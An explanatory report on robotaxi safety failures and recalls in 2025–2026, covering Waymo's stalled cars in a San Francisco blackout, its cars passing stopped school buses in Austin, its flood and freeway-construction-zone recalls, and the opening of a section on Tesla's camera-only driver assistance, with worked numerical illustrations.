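By the end of January Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

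In the invented example, the second change would help more than a large increase in staff. If half the cars could go without sending a request, requests would fall from 60 a minute to 30, and a team that clears 40 would have no lasting backlog. Without that change, staffing would have to rise by half to keep up.

Marking a region as having a power cut also makes it more reasonable for a car not to ask for a check. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 is dark on a normal day, and that the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 50% chance of being dark, so a check is sensible. In a district where 90% of the signals have lost power, the chance is about 99.999%. The car still has to judge when it is safe to cross, and staff have to remove the mark when the power returns.

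These changes deal with dark signals, but other events that affect many cars at once would produce different questions, and the number of staff available to answer them still matters. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had improved training for its emergency line and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say how many cars there were for each remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report published in March 2026 by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. It also noted that no federal standards cover this work.

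### New rules and later stalls

San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis, because that power belongs to the state. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo withheld the number of stops as a trade secret at the CPUC's conference in January. Waymo released the figure three weeks later. The city has asked for more data, including the place and duration of each stop, and for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises. Before the outage, a paper by Smith and Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, had called for such planning and proposed requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

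California's Department of Motor Vehicles updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*).

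The first rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. The second would help less in a jam, because it requires the company to send the instruction, and a car blocked by traffic cannot follow it. Neither rule covers how quickly staff must answer a car's request.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city, and some had to be towed. Many people nearby lost mobile service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that if 100 cars get stuck at once there are too few assistants to free them all. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge had made worse. It is not clear how many of the cars were waiting for an answer from an assistant and how many had no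 room to move, but marking a blackout on the map would not have helped either group.

Waymo said it had reduced the number of cars on the road before a storm flooded streets on 18 November, and it paused service at around 11 am that day, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had by then got stuck and caused traffic jams. Waymo had time to take cars off the road because a storm can be forecast. An earthquake would give no such warning, and could knock out traffic signals, cut mobile service and block streets within the same minute.

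## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: a software update that introduced an error

The robotaxis in San Francisco blocked traffic because they waited too long, but Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, failed to stop for school buses. From August 2025, cameras on the buses repeatedly filmed the cars driving past while children were getting on or off. Waymo traced the fault to a software release and updated every car by 17 November, but more violations followed.

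School buses in the United States flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while they load and unload. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for them on a two-lane road without a median, but the rules for wider roads vary, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

### Two correct rules in the wrong order

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of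 the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The error was a regression, because it appeared only with the new release. A car should stay stopped for a loading school bus, and it should not hold up priority vehicles. Both rules are sensible, but the error occurred when the software applied them together and gave the second precedence.

Waymo has not published how its software weighs such rules, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that the software compares two costs:

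cost of staying = 10 × *p*
cost of moving off while the bus's signals are active = 4,

where *p* is the predicted probability that the car is in a priority vehicle's way. The car stays as long as *p* is below 0.4. If the old prediction method gives *p* = 0.05 for a loading bus, staying costs 0.5 and the car waits. If the new method gives *p* = 0.6, staying costs 6 and the car drives off. Nobody has touched either rule or its weight. The bad ordering was there before the update, but the old predictions never triggered it.

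Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from ranking "get out of the way" above "stay put for the bus". In the example, the car must then stay stopped while the signals are active, whatever the value of *p*. This strict rule may need exceptions, for instance when a police officer waves traffic past a broken-down bus, and each exception creates a new way for the car to misread the scene and move off.

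Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon critic of Waymo's conduct in the blackout, points out that the two rules hardly conflict in practice. He argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a waiting car does not hold up a loading bus, because the bus will not leave until its door is closed and its signals are off. The conflict arose from the prediction. Priorities also matter in other situations. In a later recall, robotaxis had entered closed construction zones, possibly because the software "prioritized avoidance of other freeway hazards", according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones 13 times*.

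### From the first event to the recall

The first event that Waymo later linked to the defect was on 22 September 2025, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm folded back. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring.

On the same day in Atlanta, Georgia, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the bus's left side. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open investigation PE25013 on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rated the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

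Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it eight weeks after the first known event. The defect report to NHTSA does not mention going back to the earlier release in the meantime or keeping the cars away from school buses.

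On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied that five more violations had occurred since then. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's assurance was premature, because the installation was not complete until 17 November. The five violations were among 19 that the district's cameras filmed between 19 August and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*), so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. These incidents alone therefore don't show that the hotfix failed, although news reports have treated them as evidence that it did.

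On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during school hours, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. By then, all of them had been running the new software for at least three weeks.

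### Violations after the fix

| Date of the count | Violations by Waymo cars in Austin since August |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2025, three days before the hotfix was complete | 19 |
| Early December | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 |

The December figure comes from CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The latest four violations in the January count took place on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo told the station it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

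The Austin figures are too small to show whether the hotfix worked. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the hotfix was complete, and at most five in the eight weeks afterwards. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, that is at most one per school week. Even with no improvement, five or fewer violations in five school weeks would occur by chance about one time in four. The comparison also does not adjust for any change in the number of Waymo cars in the city.

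### A wrong answer on 12 January

The violation on 12 January is the best documented of the later ones because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account of it. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped just before 8 am on a five-lane road without a median, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car's software sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while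 the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The corrected order of rules could not have prevented this, because the rule to stay put for a school bus with active signals has no effect once the software accepts an answer that there is no such bus. The software had requested help with an uncertain case, as Waymo designed it to do, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The NTSB has not published what the assistant could see or the reason for the answer, and it has not yet determined the probable cause. Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation, since it was daylight and the weather was clear.

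The question may have been part of the problem because it combines two questions. "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A more cautious design would ask the questions separately and keep the car stopped if its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

Rare human errors also add up in a large fleet. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. For example, if there were 2,000 encounters a week, the software referred 5% of those cases to human assistants, and the assistants answered 2% of the referrals wrongly, there would be an average of two wrong answers a week.

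The NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take one to two years.

### Several causes behind one behaviour

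Every violation looks much the same from the roadside, with a car passing a stopped bus, but Waymo's explanation covers only cars that were yielding to the bus and then moved on too early. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped or slowed down. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* also describes cars that did not stop.

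The counts also suggest that the defect did not cause every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November. The district had 19 violations on video by 14 November, so at least seven of the Austin violations are not among the 12. The district's count begins in August, so some may have occurred before the faulty release reached most cars in mid-September. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta "since May 2025", and any before 20 August must have had a different cause.

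If all 12 citations came from Austin and the hotfix eliminated this defect completely, the other causes would still produce 7 of every 19 violations, or about three violations in five school weeks at the earlier rate. The district counted up to five. The hotfix may therefore have worked as Waymo designed it to and still left much of the problem unsolved.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Would the new order of rules help? |
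|---|---|---|
| The software classifies the waiting car as an obstruction | Waymo's defect report | Yes |
| The software does not recognise the bus or its signals | Videos of cars that did not slow down | No |
| An assistant gives a wrong answer | NTSB's account of 12 January | No |

The second cause is plausible because the signals can be hard to read. A flashing lamp is dark for part of every cycle, so software that looks at a single image can't tell it from a lamp that is off. In Atlanta, the car approached from the right, where the bus would have hidden the stop arm on its left side. Buses also differ, and the two in the January incidents in Austin came from different makers, Thomas Built and International.

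Waymo evidently thought recognition was worth investigating, because it collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". According to School Transportation News, the district had offered to run tests in a car park in early December, and Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks later as a result. Violations continued after that update too. A car park is a safe place to record how a bus's lights look, but it has no traffic queues, side streets or other drivers ignoring the stop arm.

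### What regression tests can miss

Before a release, engineers normally run the new software on a library of stored scenes and look for scenes that the old version passed but the new one fails. Waymo says it validated the hotfix successfully but has not described its tests for either the hotfix or the August release. The following weaknesses are therefore only possible explanations.

Suppose the library contains a recording of a car that waited 40 seconds for a bus. If the new software outputs a command to drive off 30 seconds into an open-loop replay, the test catches the error. But if the stored clip lasts only 20 seconds, it ends before the error occurs and the software passes.

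A closed-loop simulation reveals this defect only if the simulated bus and traffic cause the same prediction error as the real ones did. A simulated bus that stands still until the script ends might not cause that error.

If a test checks only for collisions and hard braking, a car that drives past a loading school bus without hitting anyone will pass. Engineers have to add a specific check that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off. They also need to review each type of scene separately, because a new version that fixes 100 scenes in the library but breaks five with school buses still raises the total number passed by 95.

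Even a well-designed test needs many scenes. If the new version makes the error in a share *e* of encounters with school buses, the chance that *n* independent test scenes all miss it is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the software makes an error in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus, a test of 300 scenes has a 55% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1,500 scenes. At that error rate, a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would commit about four violations a week. The scenes also have to differ from one another, since 1,500 recordings of the same type of bus on similar streets would be weak evidence of how the software handles other buses and streets.

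The timing of the release may have made the problem worse. Austin's school year began on 19 August, one day before the release date. Any road tests in the preceding weeks fell largely in the summer holidays, when few school buses were running. The start of term made a rare situation common, as the storm did in the earlier calculation of error rates. Engineers could have used recordings from the previous school year, but these show how cars behaved with the old software.

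Testing a repair is harder in one respect, because engineers naturally choose scenes that resemble the failures they know about, and a repair can pass all of them without fixing other causes. Koopman concludes from the repeated failures that nobody should accept, without concrete evidence, Waymo's word that a problem is fixed. He also argues that Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles on other versions of the software, which makes those miles weak evidence for the current version. Successive versions presumably have much in common, so the older miles are still some evidence. But in this case, a change to the prediction method was enough to make the earlier record with school buses unreliable.

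### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the totals are confidential.

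The majority of incidents after the fix shows that the fix did not end the behaviour, but it does not show that violations became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 25 in the next 50 weeks, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.5.

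Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations for school bus violations since March. If that is correct, it is better evidence of improvement than the winter figures from Austin, because it covers the rest of the spring term and the first months of the new school year. But citations depend on a camera or a witness, and a district without cameras on its buses may miss most violations. NHTSA's count can include incidents that never led to a ticket. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

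### Waymo's defence and the district's request

Waymo's first argument is that no collisions occurred. It adds in the defect report to NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. That is a real safeguard, but the absence of collisions is not good evidence that it worked. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023. Even if illegal passing caused all 36 deaths and the yearly estimate held throughout, that is about one death per 12 million illegal passes. Any driver, even a reckless one, could be expected to make a few dozen such passes without causing a death.

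The second argument is that Waymo's cars do better than people. In December 2025 the company said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident the company's record was "superior to human drivers". Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the defect report does not include those rates.

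The published comparisons favour human drivers. According to School Transportation News, one in 263 ordinary vehicles illegally passed a bus, compared with one in four of Waymo's, a ratio of about 65. Koopman roughly estimates that 12% of Waymo's cars did so, based on a local fleet of 200, compared with about 1% of other cars. Neither comparison accounts for robotaxis being on the road for much of the day while most private cars are parked. If a robotaxi meets ten times as many stopped school buses as a private car, the gap almost disappears in Koopman's estimate and shrinks to a factor of about six or seven in the other.

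A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped school buses, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The count for human drivers would have to include those who stopped as well as those who didn't. Until both figures are public, neither Waymo's claim nor its critics' ratios can be relied on.

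Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, points out that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since one company receives the tickets for a whole fleet and a private driver has far fewer chances to reoffend. But all the cars run the same software, so a lesson learned from one ticket should reach every car, which is supposed to be an advantage of automated driving.

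The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the morning and afternoon hours when students use the buses. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. A pause would have removed only a small part of the danger, because Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.3% of the more than 7,000 that the district had recorded for all vehicles. Some passengers would also have switched to cars with human drivers, who pass stopped school buses too. But Waymo could have withdrawn its fleet with a single decision, while the district can't take thousands of private drivers off the road.

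A narrower restriction would have cost Waymo less. Koopman suggests keeping the cars away from bus stops at scheduled times, or putting safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses. He notes that districts publish their stops and that Austin has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. In effect, Waymo would have excluded encounters with loading school buses from its operational design domain until it had shown that its cars could handle them. Late buses and changed routes would still have caused some encounters, but the restriction would have reduced violations from every cause, including causes Waymo had not yet found.

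## Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes: repairs and restrictions in 2026

Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's streets during school-bus hours, but in 2026 it restricted where they could drive. It barred them from some roads in wet weather after one drove into a flood, and it limited or stopped freeway driving three times after cars entered closed roads and lanes. Such restrictions narrow the operational design domain. Waymo could apply them within a day or so, while its software repairs took weeks and did not always fix the problem.

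### A flood that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car drove on at reduced speed. The defect is that a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" for such water, which can make it lose control. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, all in cars that can drive without a person.

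The sensing and estimating steps of the control loop had at least raised a doubt. The fault was in the decision step, so training the software on more pictures of floods would not have corrected it.

Slowing down was a sensible start. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph. A car that has slowed to 20 mph can examine the water for longer and still stop in front of it. But it must stop if it still can't tell whether the water is safe to cross. A car should cross a puddle 5 cm deep slowly, but water half a metre deep can float it at any speed.

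Waymo's report doesn't explain why the car kept going. The software may have treated stopping as a danger too, because a car stopped in a fast lane may be hit from behind. That would fit with the report covering only faster roads.

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This made the cars less likely to encounter deep water, but did not change how they would respond if they did.

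In the report, Waymo called these limits an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. NHTSA replied that Waymo had to describe the final remedy in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so. Waymo paused service during the San Francisco storm of 18 November, which suggests that it still relied heavily on restrictions.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

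Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned roadworks. This happened five more times on 19 April.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo safety committee began to review the six events on 20 April, the same day as the flood. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put new measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane next to them and entered lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

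Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the seven cars, told a television station that the trouble began where the lanes merged and that the car then drove along the construction lane at 70 mph (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). He and his fiancée felt "completely helpless" because they could not get into the driver's seat and "no one was picking up".

On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 fifth-generation systems, all those capable of driverless freeway driving. The committee had also considered "other events" that the report does not describe, so the 13 entries in April and May are a minimum.

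### Why a closed lane can look safe

Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, did not recognise the zone, or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. It is unclear from the report whether one or both causes applied in the Bay Area.

The ranking error is easier to understand from the planner's point of view, because a closed lane is often the emptiest part of the road. The following numbers are invented, like those in the school bus example. Suppose the planner gives each possible path

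cost = 1,000 × probability of a collision + penalty for crossing a line of cones.

A lorry is merging next to the car. If the car stays in its lane, the predicted probability of a collision is 3%, so the cost is 30. If it moves between the cones, the probability falls to 0.1%, and with a penalty of 10 the cost is 11, so the car crosses the cones. With a penalty of 50 it would stay in its lane, but it would still cross if the probability of a collision in its lane rose to 10%, which might even be right in an emergency.

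However, the 0.1% is probably too low, because it covers only the next few seconds, and the closed lane may contain workers or a parked lorry beyond the sensors' range.

Avoiding a hazard can explain how a car enters a closed lane, but not why it drives along it at speed. A human driver who swerved through the cones would normally brake and look for a way back. Software that does not recognise the construction zone may keep driving because it detects an open lane with no traffic ahead. Waymo's two causes could therefore have acted one after the other in the same car.

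### The June repair and the return to freeways

When Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, it promised only software improvements and additional procedures. In its amended report of 2 July, Waymo said that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks earlier and to let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered a construction zone.

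Slowing down can limit the harm after the other measures have failed. With hard braking of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 82 metres to stop, compared with 20 metres at 35 mph. But the car slows only if it has some indication that it is in a construction zone.

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, a little over five weeks after the restriction. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. The amended report does not describe any tests of the repair.

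### New entries in the autumn

Closed lanes became a problem again in October. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the documents for a new recall, 26E086, list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three incidents probably involved the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dates to the same week.

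A day after the three cars entered the closure, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing all traffic on a freeway. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones were "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that the entries had continued after the corrective measures taken in response to the May events. Waymo's own committee had decided when to end the earlier restrictions, but this time the company has to satisfy the DMV that its correction works.

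On 18 November Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets. The next day it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers. Waymo was still working on the repair for closed lanes then, so the freeway pause is the remedy for now.

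| Period in 2026 | Listed entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11–19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of known closures |
| 18 May, Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software |
| 1 October–9 November | 11 | Stopped freeway driving everywhere |

The 13 entries in spring occurred within 38 days and the 11 in autumn within 40. The rate of entries per mile may still have fallen, because the fleet was growing and Waymo had limited freeway driving for part of the spring. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the June repair helped without knowing the number of freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

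The new recall lists no incidents between the return to freeways in late June and the end of September. Waymo told reporters that the defect occurs in unusual circumstances. The repair may have worked for closures like those in the spring, and the cars may have encountered a different kind in October, but Waymo would have to publish the closure layouts to show this.

### "No collisions or injuries"

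Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. As with the school buses, this is weak evidence of safety. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be about a 31% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 independent entries. The three entries on 9 November were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

The statement does not cover the second recall. According to Claims Journal, that recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. The article does not mention whether anyone was hurt.

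### Cones, temporary signs and closures without either

A robotaxi's map shows where the lanes normally run. Roadworks can make the map wrong overnight, and the car then has to work out the lanes from what the crew has put on the road. Planned closures are easier to handle because a road agency can publish them in advance and the company can add them to the map. The roadworks were planned in all six Phoenix entries. But crews start early, finish late or move the cones during a shift, so even an accurate schedule doesn't show exactly where the car may drive.

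Cones close a lane without blocking it. Suppose that they stand 25 metres apart. A car is about 5 metres long and fits easily through each gap, so the software has to connect the cones into a line and treat that line as a wall. If it misses one cone, the gap grows to 50 metres and can look like an opening. If it detects each cone with a probability of 90%, the chance of missing at least one in a row of 20 is

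1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

With 99% detection, the chance is still 18%. A real car does better because its sensors record each cone many times as it approaches. But glare, spray or a lorry in the next lane can hide several cones for longer.

A temporary sign may also stand on the verge where the map shows no sign. Workers may leave it beside the ramp during the day even though the closure applies only at night, so the car has to read the hours on the sign and compare them with the time. An unsure driver can watch what other cars do, and so can software, but at night there may be no other cars on the road.

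Police sometimes close a road without cones or signs. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a "traffic break", in which a California patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews remove debris or deal with a crash. Drivers usually overtake a slow vehicle when there is room, but they must stay behind this one. Hogan did so, although he found his first traffic break confusing, and he argues that driving depends on such social behaviour as well as on rules.

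The June update improved how the car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen far from roadworks, so that improvement might not have applied in November.

### An officer behind a passing bus

The cars in the second recall may not stay stopped after stopping for an officer's signal, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's recall information.

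A red light stays on for as long as drivers have to wait, but an officer may raise a hand for only two seconds before turning to traffic on another street, and the stopped drivers are expected to remember the instruction. Suppose a passing bus then hides the officer from a robotaxi for four seconds. If the software discards a signal two seconds after it stops detecting the officer, the car goes back to following the traffic light while the bus is still passing. If the light is green, the car drives into a junction where the officer may have let other traffic go.

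If the software never discarded the signal, it would cause the opposite problem, because the car would still be waiting after the officer had left. The car should stay where it is while the software can't tell whether the officer is still there. Once the software detects that the officer has gone, the car could proceed with care or ask a remote assistant.

Waymo finished installing this update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The recall covers software older than an update of 17 September, so the installation probably took about seven weeks. Waymo has not said publicly how its software now retains a signal. Such an update also has to handle other cases that Hogan raises, such as when the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer, or when an officer sends the car towards a freeway it is not allowed to use.

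The events of 2026 failed at different points between detection and response:

| Event | Did the software detect the hazard? | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, 20 April | Yes, as possibly impassable | Slowed down and drove in |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | No | Drove past the signs |
| Cones in the Bay Area, 18 May | Unclear | Drove between the cones |
| Officer at a junction | Yes, at first | Stopped, then moved off |

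Better recognition would have helped most in Phoenix. Stopping the car at the flood would have required a different rule for how the software handles uncertainty, rather than better recognition.

### The same mistake several times in a day

The entries came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too.

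The number of entries then depends on how often the cars pass and how long the company takes to react:

entries ≈ cars per hour × hours until someone intervenes.

If a robotaxi reaches the closure every ten minutes and each one misreads it, seven cars will enter within about an hour. In its report, Waymo does not state when the cars entered on 18 May or whether all seven passed the same cones.

A warning can also spread faster through a fleet than among human drivers. After the first entry, staff could mark the closure on the map for every car, as they can now do for a district with a power cut. But somebody has to notice the first entry. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not report that it is in one, so passengers, road crews and police may be the first to know. In Phoenix, eight days passed between the first entry and the next five, and the committee's review began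 only after all six. The report does not say when Waymo learned of the first entry.

### Repairing the software or restricting the cars

Freeway restrictions inconvenience passengers immediately. Before Waymo had permission to use freeways, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about how long its cars took to cross the city, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A freeway ban also moves trips onto city streets, where the cars meet more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. The ban removes the danger they pose to freeway workers, but its overall effect on safety depends on how well the cars drive on those streets.

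A repair keeps the service running or restores it, but it takes engineering time and can introduce a regression, as the August 2025 update did with school buses. If the repair is incomplete, cars can also repeat the original fault while in service. Waymo's cars were back on freeways for more than four months after the June update, and for the last six weeks of that time they were again entering closed lanes.

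The two remedies also need different evidence. Waymo can verify a freeway ban from its cars' location records, because any car on a freeway breaks the ban. To verify a repair, Waymo has to show that its cars will behave correctly at closures they have not encountered. As with the school buses, that takes many different test scenes.

A restriction works only as well as the company can predict where the hazard will be:

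| Restriction | What Waymo has to know in advance | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| No freeways | Where the freeways are | Very little |
| No roads with planned closures | The road agency's schedule | Emergency repairs, crews that start early |
| No flood-prone fast roads in heavy rain | The weather and where water collects | A blocked drain, a burst water main |

Waymo can ban its cars from all freeways without a forecast because freeway locations are fixed, but it needs one to restrict driving on roads that might flood, and it has to choose how cautious to be. Suppose that rain is forecast for 1,000 road-hours (one road for one hour each) and that the road floods in ten of them. A cautious rule might close 400 road-hours, including nine of the flooded ones, while a looser rule might close 50, including six. The cautious rule avoids three more floods but closes 350 more road-hours,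 nearly all of them passable. Neither rule avoids every flood, so the cars still need software that stops them before they enter deep water.

Cars may also be out already when the streets flood, as several were in the San Francisco storm.

Waymo can hardly avoid hand signals by narrowing its cars' operational design domain. It could keep them away from stadiums after a match, when police often direct traffic, but an officer may also step into any junction after a crash or a power cut, and no map or forecast can predict where.

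## Cameras in glare, fog and dust: Tesla's driver assistance and the person supervising it

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is driver assistance rather than an ADS, so a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and correct its mistakes. Tesla states in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Fog or a low sun can impair the cameras and the person's view at the same time.

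### How a camera measures distance

A camera records the direction that light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so software has to infer distance from clues such as size. If an object is *H* metres tall and its image is *h* pixels tall, its distance is

*Z* = *f* × *H* / *h*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 30 pixels tall at 50 metres and 15 pixels tall at 100 metres. Measuring it one pixel too small adds less than 2 metres to the estimate at 50 metres, but about 7 metres at 100.

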